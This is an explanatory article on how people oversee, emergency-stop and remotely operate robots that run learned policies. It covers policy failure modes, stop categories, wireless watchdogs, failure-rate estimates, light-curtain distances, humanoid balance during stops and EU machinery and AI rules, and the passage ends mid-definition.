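# Human oversight, emergency stops and remote operation for robots that run learned policies

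## Learned robot policies and what can interrupt them

Human oversight of a robot means watching it work, stopping it, advising it or taking over its controls. Factories have relied on emergency stop buttons and fences for decades, and both suit a robot that repeats a program an engineer wrote. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes in its technical manual that such a robot moves predictably as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, although a rarely used branch of the program can still surprise people nearby.

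Many newer robots run a learned policy, which is a controller trained on data or in simulation to turn sensor readings into robot actions. Because the policy's rules aren't written out, nobody can read them beforehand and list everything the robot will do, so part of the protection has to come from outside the policy. Safety gating means the mechanisms and rules that determine whether a policy's action goes ahead, changes or stops, and who makes that decision.

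### How a learned policy produces motion

Most policies for handling objects are trained by imitation. Human operators steer a robot through a task many times. The recordings pair camera and joint-sensor readings with the operator's next action, and training adjusts a neural network until it gives similar actions for similar readings. According to Agia's 2026 Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, large-scale imitation has produced the most compelling results in robot manipulation so far. Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, a formula scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Developers often use it for walking, and some use it to refine a policy first trained by imitation.

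A vision-language-action model maps camera images and a plain-language instruction to low-level motor commands. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot data. OpenVLA, for example, an open model from 2024 that researchers still use for experiments, takes one image and one instruction and generates seven values, one for each dimension of the arm's action (Godwin, *CalVLA*, 2026). For each value, the network assigns probabilities to a set of bins, and in Godwin's tests the robot executed the most probable bin. The cycle then repeats with a new image.

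Many other policies issue their actions in chunks. The network predicts the next several actions, and the robot carries out the first few before the network processes a new observation. If a hand enters the workspace just after an observation, the robot does not respond to it until the next one, unless something outside the policy intervenes.

### Why policies fail, often without warning

A policy trained only on demonstrations without mistakes has no examples of how to recover from one. Suppose the policy closes the gripper a centimetre to the left of a cup. The arm is now in a position that few or no demonstrations contain, so the policy's next action is less accurate and takes the arm further from anything in the training data. These errors compound over a long task. Changes in the scene or the instruction can also set off compounding errors. Agia lists changes in the shape, position and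 appearance of objects, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, and incidental features of the scene that happened to correlate with success in training.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on simulated manipulation tasks, with and without disturbances. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 percent of attempts without disturbances and in about 40 to 63 percent with them. Blocking part of the view had the largest effect, reducing success rates to a third of normal on average. A delay between the model's output and the robot's movement reduced them by about half. Scores under normal conditions were also a poor predictor of performance with disturbances. Two models scored 94 and 95 percent under normal conditions, but the lower-scoring one did almost nine points better than the other with disturbances.

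Better training can reduce how much a policy's success rate falls when a scene looks different. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports average drops of 38 and 52 points for two existing models under visual changes, against 12.5 points for a model trained to ignore incidental features. That model still succeeded only about 70 percent of the time in the changed scenes. The tests are deliberately hard, so they are weak evidence of how often a robot fails in a particular warehouse, where the lighting and objects may hardly change from day to day. But they strongly suggest that a robot with a good laboratory score still needs someone or something that can step in.

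A policy's own probabilities may not drop when it is failing. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) found that the confidence of such models does not match their actual rate of success. In Godwin's test, unmodified OpenVLA succeeded on 58 of 100 simulated set-ups. In a random pair of one failed and one successful attempt, the failed one had the lower confidence only about 45 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. Imitation trains the network to reproduce an operator's next action, so a high probability means that one action stands out from the alternatives. It does not show whether the cup is still in the gripper, and the robot can go on issuing confident actions after a missed grasp. This result comes from one older model on one simulated benchmark, and Godwin also found that further training on successes and failures improves the signal.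 Without such training, though, high confidence is weak evidence that the task is going well.

In some failures, the policy switches between conflicting plans from one moment to the next, and the arm jerks or hits something. In others, the motion is steady, but the robot stalls or drifts away from the task. Agia points out that erratic motion needs a fast reaction, while a robot that is only stuck can usually wait.

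### A humanoid in a factory cell and a taxi in Austin

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Siemens set up a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot, in a conveyor cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot walks between two stations, picks up a one-inch cube and puts it down. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of invisible beams, guards the side people can approach. If anyone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop button, a safety controller wirelessly commands the robot to stop and stay standing.

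The other machine is a driverless taxi. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the opposite side of the road, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, received it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026).

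Neither account covers how much of the machine's controller was learned. The steps from a broken light beam or an unresolved question to a safe outcome are much the same regardless of how much was.

### The chain from hazard to safe state

An intervention works only if someone or something notices the hazard and decides that it calls for action, the command gets to the robot, and the robot reaches a safe state before anyone is harmed. A failure at any of these steps is enough to defeat the intervention, so a robot with perfect brakes can still hit a child if nobody notices the child or if the supervisor's command arrives two seconds late.

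Ding and colleagues measured some of the link times in the humanoid cell and took the others from data sheets and settings. The table groups their figures.

| Link in the chain | What happens in the humanoid cell | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The light curtain registers a broken beam | 11 ms |
| Decide | The safety controller reads the signal and runs its logic | 19–50 ms |
| Send | A wireless message travels to the robot, and the robot's computer processes it | 35–59 ms |
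| Reach a safe state | The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

At worst this adds up to about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it from the robot's own movement. That total assumes the wireless link is working normally. The system tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost, and a delay that long would bring the total closer to 1.3 seconds. Safety engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a person who has just crossed the light curtain covers almost 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, more than the depth of the cell. Even an automatic stop can therefore come too late if the curtain is too close to the robot.

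The safe state depends on the machine. An arm bolted to the floor can simply stop. More generally, a minimal risk condition is the state a robot should reach when it cannot safely continue, such as parked at the kerb for a car or standing still in balance for a humanoid. A stationary car may not be in this state, for example if it has stopped in a fast lane. According to best-practice guidance from an industry consortium, AVSC (2023), driverless vehicles should reach a minimal risk condition by themselves when they meet conditions they were not designed to handle.

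The Austin taxi went through the chain in an unusual order, stopping before it sent its query, so waiting a few seconds did little harm. The same delay could be dangerous in the humanoid cell, because the robot may be in mid-stride when someone walks in.

### What each intervener can and cannot catch

Hardware stops are either emergency stops, which a person triggers by hand, or protective stops, which a sensor or monitor triggers to protect people or equipment. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop, and that the stop hold until someone deliberately releases the device. The release alone must not restart the machine. In a protective stop, a presence sensor might send a signal to the robot's safety input. Standards also sort stops into categories by what happens to the power, and engineers can estimate how often the hardware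 will fail. Both kinds of stop have the advantage of not depending on the policy's output, so a light curtain trips whether the policy's confidence is high or low.

The light curtain detects very little besides something crossing its beams. It doesn't detect a robot crushing a part or putting one in the wrong box. The emergency button covers more kinds of trouble because a person can press it in response to anything they see, but that person has to be nearby, watching and quick. This is why the ABB manual treats the button as a complement to other safeguards, and why OSHA's manual advises against using complementary measures as the main protection when the initial risk is medium or higher. The humanoid cell also uses the light curtain as its main protection, with the button as a supplement.

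A runtime monitor is software that watches the robot during operation and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It can catch problems that a light curtain cannot detect, such as a policy that keeps changing course or a task that has stalled, and it does not tire as a human supervisor would. But it may be wrong in the same situations as the policy. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and finds that the faster a method is and the fewer resources it uses, the less it reveals about whether the robot is really doing its task. Written rules can give strong guarantees, but only for the conditions they cover and only if the robot's estimate of its surroundings is right. A trained monitor's reliability depends on how well it handles situations outside its training data. Signals from inside the policy take almost no extra computation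 to obtain, but they describe the policy rather than the world.

A person on site comes closest to judging whether the robot is doing what it should. He or she can notice things the robot was not programmed to detect, such as a smell of burning or a colleague about to step backwards. This oversight takes up the person's attention. Wan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of takeover, the moment at which a person replaces the policy as the source of the robot's actions. In a human-gated takeover, the person decides when it is needed and so has to keep watching. In a robot-gated takeover, the robot's own monitor decides and alerts the person. This frees the person to do other things but leaves him or her unaware of any failure the monitor misses. The monitor may also alert the person too late to prevent harm, or so often that it saves no time.

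In remote assistance, a distant person answers questions or suggests a path while the robot keeps control of its motion. In remote driving, the person controls the motion directly, in real time; for robots other than vehicles, this is usually called teleoperation. The British standards body BSI (2023) explicitly excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, but gives a remote driver the authority to overrule the automated system. Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, while Tesla allows its operators to drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

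A remote driver needs a working connection throughout the journey. Latency, the delay before an event reaches the operator's screen or a command reaches the robot, reduces the time available for a stop. A remote assistant can work with a slower connection but cannot prevent a sudden collision. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its agents do not continuously watch the cars, that they take seconds to answer, and that the car is responsible for avoiding collisions. If the connection fails, the cars of several companies pull over by themselves, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office.

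In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour (about 7.6 metres per second) braked but still struck a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent became involved only after the collision, first to call the emergency services and later to direct the car to the kerb. An agent who waits for requests from the car can help when its software flags uncertainty, but will not receive a request about a hazard the software has missed.

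## Designing an emergency stop and showing that it works

A robot is easiest to stop if it becomes harmless when it loses power. An arm bolted to the floor stays put once its brakes close, and a wheeled base on a level floor soon rolls to a halt. A walking robot falls over without power, so it needs a different kind of stop. For arms and wheeled bases, engineers can build the stop from parts that factories have used for decades, and they can use a standard method to estimate how often those parts will fail.

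### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. In a typical arm, the brakes need electricity to stay open, so springs clamp them shut when the power goes. This happens even if the software fails. But the motors can no longer help slow the arm, so it may leave its planned path and swing further than it would under controlled braking.

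In a category 1 stop, the motors brake first and then lose power, so the arm can stay on its path and come to rest without a jolt. A timer usually cuts the power after a fixed delay even if the braking has failed, so a faulty motor drive lengthens the stop but doesn't prevent it.

A category 2 stop leaves the power on. The robot holds its position and can resume quickly, which is convenient if someone only leans in to collect a part. But a robot with live motors can move again if something goes wrong, so a separate safety function has to check that it is standing still. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a machine to cut the energy supply to the parts concerned after a normal stop. If the work requires the power to stay on, the machine must instead monitor and maintain the stop.

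Under IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0, which cuts power immediately, often suits a small, light arm. A wheeled base with a tall load might tip over if its brakes lock at speed, so category 1, a short controlled slowdown followed by a power cut, is safer. If the base works on ramps, it also needs parking brakes that engage when the power is off.

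### Why the button is only a backup

The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stop devices to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", and ISO 13850 gives them the same role.

The reason is mostly time. If a gripper is moving at one metre per second towards someone's head, and an alert colleague takes one second to notice and hit the button, the gripper travels a metre before the stop begins. In the 11 milliseconds that the humanoid cell's light curtain needs, it would travel about a centimetre. The person in danger may also be alone, or unable to reach the button because a hand is trapped.

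A learned policy probably adds to the hazards that only a person would notice. This is a good reason to install more emergency stop buttons and place them better, but not to remove the fence.

### Keeping the stop independent of the policy

In a sound design for a fixed arm, the button's wires run to a safety controller, a small computer built and certified for this one job. When the button is pressed, the safety controller switches off two contactors, heavy relays in the arm's power supply. The computer that runs the policy is not part of this circuit, so it may be notified of a stop but cannot delay or prevent one. A simple way to test the design is to ask whether the button would still work if the policy's computer froze while commanding full speed.

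The most serious design error is to send the stop through the computer that runs the policy, for example as a message that triggers a zero-speed command from the policy's software. This is quick to build and works in demonstrations, but it fails when the software hangs or the processor overloads, which is also when someone is likely to need the stop. A software stop is fine as a convenience if the robot also has a hardware stop.

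The humanoid cell shows how hard this is to avoid on some robots. Its light curtain, button and safety controller are certified parts, but the stop command goes to a program on the robot's own Linux computer, which also runs the balancing policy. Ding and colleagues point out that this computer is not safety-rated, so they make no reliability claim for anything after the command reaches it. The robot's own lidar, a laser scanner, can also halt it in front of obstacles, but they leave it out of the safety argument because nobody has established how reliable or independent it is.

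Safety functions must also stay independent of the learned policy as the robot keeps learning. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. A policy can therefore keep getting better at grasping a cup, but further training must not raise the speed limit that protects people near the robot.

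### Latching and reset

An emergency stop has to latch, meaning that it holds until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the robot. Otherwise, if a colleague released the button while a technician was reaching into the cell to free a jammed part, the robot could start moving and hit the technician.

The light curtain in the humanoid cell works the same way. After any stop, an operator has to clear the beams or release the button, and then confirm on a control panel that the robot may move again. The operator should be able to see the whole danger zone from the panel. If that isn't possible, the Machinery Regulation requires a control system that prevents starting while someone is inside, or else a warning signal that gives people time to get out or prevent the start.

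A learned policy complicates the restart. If it issues actions in chunks, it may still hold actions computed before the stop, when the scene looked different. The arm may also have stopped in a position that isn't in the training data. It seems prudent to discard the leftover actions, move the arm to a known starting position and restart the policy from a new image.

### Wireless stops and the watchdog

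A wired emergency stop button fails safely because the robot can run only while current flows through the button's closed contacts. Pressing the button interrupts the current and stops the robot, and so does a cut in the cable.

A wireless emergency stop must also work when the radio link fails. If the button transmitted only when someone pressed it, the robot could not distinguish an unpressed button from one with a flat battery. The safety controller therefore sends a stream of "all is well" messages, and the robot may move only while they keep arriving. A watchdog timer on the receiving side restarts with each valid message. If the timer runs out, the robot stops.

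The humanoid cell uses PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol that adds a sequence number and a checksum to each message so that the receiver can detect lost, repeated or corrupted messages, even over an ordinary wireless network. The cell tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds, which is the watchdog's time limit. Ding and colleagues could keep this limit fairly low because the robot stays within range of one wireless access point. A robot that roams a warehouse has to switch between access points, and each switch can delay messages. Each time the team deliberately cut the link, the robot came to a standstill.

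The EU Machinery Regulation requires a watchdog on remote-controlled mobile machinery, which must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The regulation also requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation on any machine.

A portable stop button can also be confused with one that is switched off, since the handsets look much the same and a person in a hurry will grab whichever is closest. ISO 13850 calls for designers to prevent this confusion, for instance with a button that lights up only while it is connected. A fixed button on or near the machine is still necessary in case the handset is out of reach.

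### How engineers estimate the chance of failure

ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades each safety function with a performance level from a to e. The grade depends on the PFHD, the probability that the function fails dangerously in an hour of operation. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the stop from working when needed, so a fault that halts the robot unnecessarily doesn't count. Level c allows a PFHD of up to 3 × 10⁻⁶, and level e, the highest, requires less than 10⁻⁷. ISO 13850 sets level c as the minimum for an emergency stop, and a riskier machine needs a higher level. Siemens' *Application manual SIRIUS Safety Integrated* lists emergency stop circuits for levels c and e.

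The estimate starts from how long each part lasts before it fails dangerously. Contactors wear out with use, so manufacturers quote their lifetime in switching cycles. To convert this to hours, the engineer has to assume how often the machine will stop. The estimate then accounts for redundancy: with two contactors in series, either one can cut the power, so the stop still works if one welds shut.

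Redundancy is of little use if nobody notices the first failure, because the robot would then run for years on one good contactor. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. For example, a small auxiliary contact can signal whether each contactor opened, and the safety controller blocks a restart if one did not. The highest design grades require coverage of at least 99 percent.

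The remaining worry is a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a power surge or an overheated cabinet, disables both channels. Suppose each contactor fails dangerously once in ten million hours, and only a yearly test would reveal the fault. If the failures were independent, both contactors would fail at a rate of about (10⁻⁷)² × 8,760, or 9 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. If 10 percent of failures hit both at once, the rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, over a hundred times higher. ISO 13849-1 therefore has a checklist of precautions, such as separating the cables and using different technologies, and requires a redundant design to score at least 65 points on it.

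In 2023, Siemens published an example emergency stop for its customers, and Ding and colleagues reproduce the results. The example divides the stop into detection, evaluation and reaction, and adds up their failure rates. The table also gives the figures under IEC 62061, a parallel standard with its own calculation method.

| Part of the chain | Hardware | PFHD, ISO 13849-1 | PFHD, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
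| Detection | Emergency stop button with two monitored channels | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years of continuous operation. This figure is calculated from component data and assumptions, not observed, and the two methods' results for the contactors alone differ by a factor of five. Both totals are still well within level e.

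The total covers only the path from a pressed button to an open contactor, so it is not the chance that the robot hurts someone. It leaves out the arm's mechanical brakes and assumes that somebody presses the button. If a hazard that only the button can stop arises once a month, and staff press the button in time nine times out of ten, they would miss one hazard every ten months. That is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, almost 19,000 times the failure rate of the hardware. At rates like these, better electronics would not noticeably reduce the risk.

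A light curtain's failure rate has the same gap. It measures how often the curtain would fail to report a broken beam, but it doesn't cover a person who is already inside the cell when the robot starts, or a part that flies out over the curtain.

The total also does not apply to the humanoid cell, where a wireless message and a balancing policy replace the contactors. Ding and colleagues have not yet recalculated the detection and evaluation figures for their own hardware, and they have no failure rate for the reaction.

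### How far away the light curtain has to be

A reliable stop can still be too slow. ISO 13855 deals with this by setting a minimum distance between a protective device and the hazard. Ding and colleagues use the formula

S = K × T + C

where S is the distance and T is the time from the moment a person crosses the curtain until the robot has stopped. K is an assumed approach speed, which the standard fixes at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before a beam registers it. It equals 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects.

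The cell's worst-case response time is 1.1 seconds (1.12 before rounding), so S for a walking person is 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 metres before adding C. If the curtain can detect an object 30 millimetres wide, C adds another 13 centimetres.

That time includes only 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, the longest normal delay. A safe distance must cover the longest delay the system tolerates, so the sum should use the watchdog limit instead. That makes T about 1.27 seconds and the distance about 2.0 metres before C is added. Ding and colleagues say a certifiable calculation must use the watchdog limit, but their printed total leaves it out.

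The formula also assumes that the hazard stays in place, but a walking robot may be moving towards the curtain. Ding and colleagues estimate its advance as its speed multiplied by the response time, plus a braking distance. They give no walking speed for the cell. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025) describes tests by a German research institute in which the same model walked at about 1 metre per second in its fast mode. At that speed it would cover up to 1.27 metres during the response, which brings the required distance to about 3.3 metres, more than the length of the cell. At 0.3 metres per second the advance is under 40 centimetres. These figures leave out the separate braking distance but are still pessimistic, because the robot is already slowing down for much of the response time. Even so, they show why the team limits both the robot's speed and the points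 it may walk to.

A fixed arm that halts in 0.3 seconds, with the same curtain and controller but a wired connection, has a total response time of about 0.36 seconds and needs only 58 centimetres before C is added. For most cells, a faster stop or a lower speed will save far more floor space than a faster sensor.

The third edition of ISO 13855, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), changes the formula to S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz. DDS replaces C and, as the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation explains, accounts for reaching over, through and under the protective field. Z covers further supplements. Designers must now also count any movement of the danger point after the curtain trips, including the robot's own advance. The summary of changes in BSI's *Safety of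 machinery* (2024) lists a new method for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction. A cell designed today should use the new formula, and the 2.0 metres above is best read as a lower bound.

### What the rules require in December 2026

ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 cover stopping for machinery in general. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies to industrial robots. It describes several ways for people and robots to share a space. In one, the robot halts when a person enters, and a safety function checks that it stays still. In another, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops if the gap becomes too small. Ding and colleagues note that the standard is based on the assumption that a robot is safe once it stops or loses power, which is true of the arms it was written for. Standards like these are voluntary, but following them is the usual way to show that a machine complies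 with the law.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Machines that manufacturers put on the market under the directive before that date may stay on sale. The regulation does not cover road vehicles, including driverless taxis, or machinery built for temporary use in research laboratories.

Many of the regulation's stopping rules will be familiar to factory engineers, including visible and quickly accessible buttons, latching, and a stop that works in every operating mode. Where machines work together, the stop must also halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a conveyor pushing boxes into a stationary arm. Other rules cover machines that learn or move by themselves. A machine with what the regulation calls self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, and people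 must be able to correct it at all times. If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, the manufacturer must use one of the regulation's stricter assessment procedures.

That last rule gives manufacturers a reason not to use learned components in the stop function. A learned policy that only packs boxes would not trigger the stricter procedure if a conventional light curtain and button handle the stop, but a trained camera system that decides when the arm must stop for a person probably would. The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the rule covers a network that stops learning once it leaves the factory, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

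Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is less detailed than the machinery rules, since it sets no stopping time or failure rate and doesn't require the stop to be independent of the AI. The safe state is a useful addition, because halting a program in the middle of a movement may leave the machine in a dangerous position.

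Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet apply to factory robots, and it may never apply to them directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation also removed machinery from the list of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including those of Article 14, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

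Trade unionists have criticised the delay. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The brake never engages, and there is no record to show the driver why. Manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The Omnibus has already narrowed the definition, which now depends on the provider's declared purpose and excludes systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience.

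The gap is narrower than the forklift example suggests. The ordinary duty to fit a working emergency stop applies throughout, and from January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will also require self-evolving machines to record their software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Ståhl and Romani do have a point about access, though, because the records serve only to prove compliance when an authority asks for them. The injured worker's colleagues would have no right to see them under this rule.

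### How stops fail in everyday use

Cutting the power can itself create a hazard. A vacuum gripper that loses its pump may drop a 20-kilogram box on the person the stop was supposed to protect. The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing the machine holds can fall or fly out, even after a power failure. Designers can use a gripper that springs hold closed, or a valve that traps the vacuum long enough to clear the area. A gripper that stays shut may be holding someone's fingers, so it needs a manual release. Even when nothing falls, the stop can leave a part half inserted or hanging from one gripper finger, so the person who resets the robot should check the part before letting the policy continue.

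Other stops fail because people can't easily reach the button. On the RBQ, a legged robot, the physical button is on the robot's rear, according to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, so anyone pressing it has to walk up to a machine that may be moving unpredictably. The operator's app has a second emergency button, but a passer-by won't have the app. Fraunhofer IPA recommends that everyone near a humanoid be able to reach a means of stopping it in an emergency. In a fenced cell, a button at each entrance and workstation achieves this. It is much harder with a robot that moves around a building, where the closest wall button may be 30 metres away or may stop a different machine.

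Nuisance trips, which are stops without a real hazard, do damage gradually. In the humanoid cell, the robot can break the light curtain's beams if it strays too close, and a burst of radio interference can make the watchdog timer expire. After every stop, a person has to check the cell and confirm the restart. Twenty two-minute stops in a shift would take 40 minutes, and sooner or later someone will tape over a sensor or wedge a switch to avoid them. Ding and colleagues plan to measure the rate of nuisance trips but have not yet done so, so we don't know whether people could work with their cell every day.

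The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A longer watchdog limit tolerates more interference, but each extra 100 milliseconds means moving the curtain back another 16 centimetres. Moving the curtain outwards keeps the robot clear of the beams but takes up floor space that the factory may need. Staff also need an ordinary pause button, because people who have only the emergency stop will use it for every small interruption. Such frequent use wears out the contactors faster than the failure estimate assumed. According to the RBQ manual, repeated unnecessary use can also add risk because the robot loses controlled stability.

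The Machinery Regulation requires protective devices that are not easy to bypass, and it favours designs that allow essential maintenance without disabling those devices. If a technician must work with a guard open, the machine needs a lockable mode in which dangerous parts move only while the technician holds down a control, and only under reduced risk, for example at low speed. Providing such a mode gives staff less reason to bypass the guard. The calculated failure rate does not reveal a bypass, because it stays at 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ even after someone has wedged the switch.

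## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

Unlike a fixed arm, a walking humanoid stays upright only while its motors have power, its sensors work and its balance controller keeps running. Its usual safe state is standing still, which it has to maintain actively. Machinery standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, and Ding and colleagues call the mismatch between this assumption and humanoids the fail-passive gap.

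### When the balance controller has to carry out the stop

On many humanoids the balance controller is a learned policy, so engineers cannot make the stop fully independent of learned software. They can separate it from a policy that decides which box to pick up, but not from the policy that keeps the robot standing, because that policy has to carry out the stop. If someone presses the button because the robot has started to stagger, the stop depends on the same policy that is already failing to keep the robot balanced.

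A software fault, a lost sensor signal, a motor at its limit or a hard push could each prevent the balance controller from keeping the robot upright, during the stop or while the robot stands waiting afterwards. Nobody has established how often this happens, so the humanoid cell has no failure rate for its last link. In the meantime, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting how often the robot has to stop, keeping its walking speed within what the controller can recover from, and physically protecting people from a fall.

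The stop category is also unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to category 1, because the motors brake under power. But the robot then stays powered so it can stand, which looks more like category 2, and the standards don't accept category 2 for an emergency stop. A humanoid could meet category 1 if it reached a posture that is stable without power, such as a deep crouch, before cutting power.

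Agility Robotics, the American maker of a humanoid called Digit, first relied on a remote emergency stop and then added an external safety controller, according to its *Built for the Real World*. When communication with that controller failed, the robot fell, so the safety equipment had created a new hazard. Agility then put a safety controller on the robot itself and added a category 1 stop. This stop keeps the motors powered until Digit can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

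Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's onboard controller provides safety functions that meet performance level d, the second-highest grade. This is an improvement over an ordinary computer, but the rating alone doesn't show how often the legs bring the robot to a stable stop. Agility kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

### Why the timing of the command matters

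A humanoid with both feet on the ground has a wide base and can slow down quickly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally can't freeze, because its body is already moving past the standing foot. The controller first has to put the swinging foot down in the right place, then bring the robot to rest over it.

A simple model gives an idea of where that place is. Treat the robot as a single weight on a massless leg, moving forward at speed v and at a constant height h above the floor. To come to rest, it needs a foot on the capture point, which lies ahead of the weight by a distance of

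v × √(h / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the weight is 0.7 metres up, a plausible figure for a robot of the G1's size, the square root comes to 0.27 seconds. At 0.3 metres per second the capture point is only 8 centimetres ahead, and the standing foot may already cover it. At 1 metre per second it is 27 centimetres ahead, so the robot has to take at least one more step before it can stand still.

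Braking too hard can itself make a humanoid fall. The floor slows the robot by pushing back on its feet, far below its centre of mass, so the force that slows it also tips it forward. Beyond a certain point, the balance controller can't correct the tipping. Engineers therefore want the shortest stop that keeps the robot within the controller's limits, whereas with a fixed arm they mostly want the shortest stop the machine can manage.

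In *Emergent walking stop using 3-D ZMP modification criteria map for humanoid robot* (2007), Takubo, Tanaka and colleagues proposed an emergency stop that changes a humanoid robot's planned motion by an amount that depends on when the command arrives. Their method adjusts the path of the zero-moment point, roughly the point on the floor where the robot's weight and braking forces balance, so that it stays beneath the feet.

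Whoever positions the light curtain should calculate its distance from the robot using the slowest stop, which will usually be one that begins with a foot in the air. Using the average stop would place the curtain too close.

### What the Siemens team could certify

The links that engineers can assess with established methods account for only about 0.1 seconds of the humanoid cell's worst-case response time. The other 91 percent begins when the stop message reaches the robot, and Ding and colleagues can measure that part but not certify it. The standard calculation of the required distance to the light curtain therefore depends mostly on a time that nobody can guarantee.

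The team installed an industrial software controller on the robot's own computer, next to the balancing policy, so that the stop command travels through a standard interface almost all the way. This makes the weak link easier to locate, because only the hand-over from that controller to the policy and the policy's response remain outside the standard interface. A safety-rated computer could help with the hand-over, but the policy's behaviour would be as uncertain as before.

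Ding and colleagues then tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They interrupted the link by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired uplink, or halting the safety controller, and tried each method three times. In all twelve trials the G1 reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not topple. These times roughly match the watchdog limit plus the measured stopping times, although the slowest trial took about a tenth of a second longer than that sum.

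The result is encouraging because a lost link is the fault that used to make Digit fall. But twelve stops is a small sample. Even if one stop in ten ended in a fall, twelve good stops in a row would happen more than a quarter of the time. The team also doesn't report at what point in the step each interruption came, which is the variable most likely to affect the outcome.

More importantly, the cell's main protective function has no trial results yet. Ding and colleagues plan 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations. These include a person breaking the beams while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down, and someone pressing the emergency stop button. They also leave the full relationship between walking speed and stopping distance to a follow-up study.

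### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a stop works from some states and not from others, it would help to know which state the robot is in. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" Their answer starts from a separate fallback controller that takes over from the learned policy to bring the robot to a minimal risk condition, in this case standing on both feet with the arms raised beside the body.

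They define the safe-stoppability of a state x as a probability:

V(x) = P(the robot reaches the stable pose in time, with no failure on the way | the stop begins in state x)

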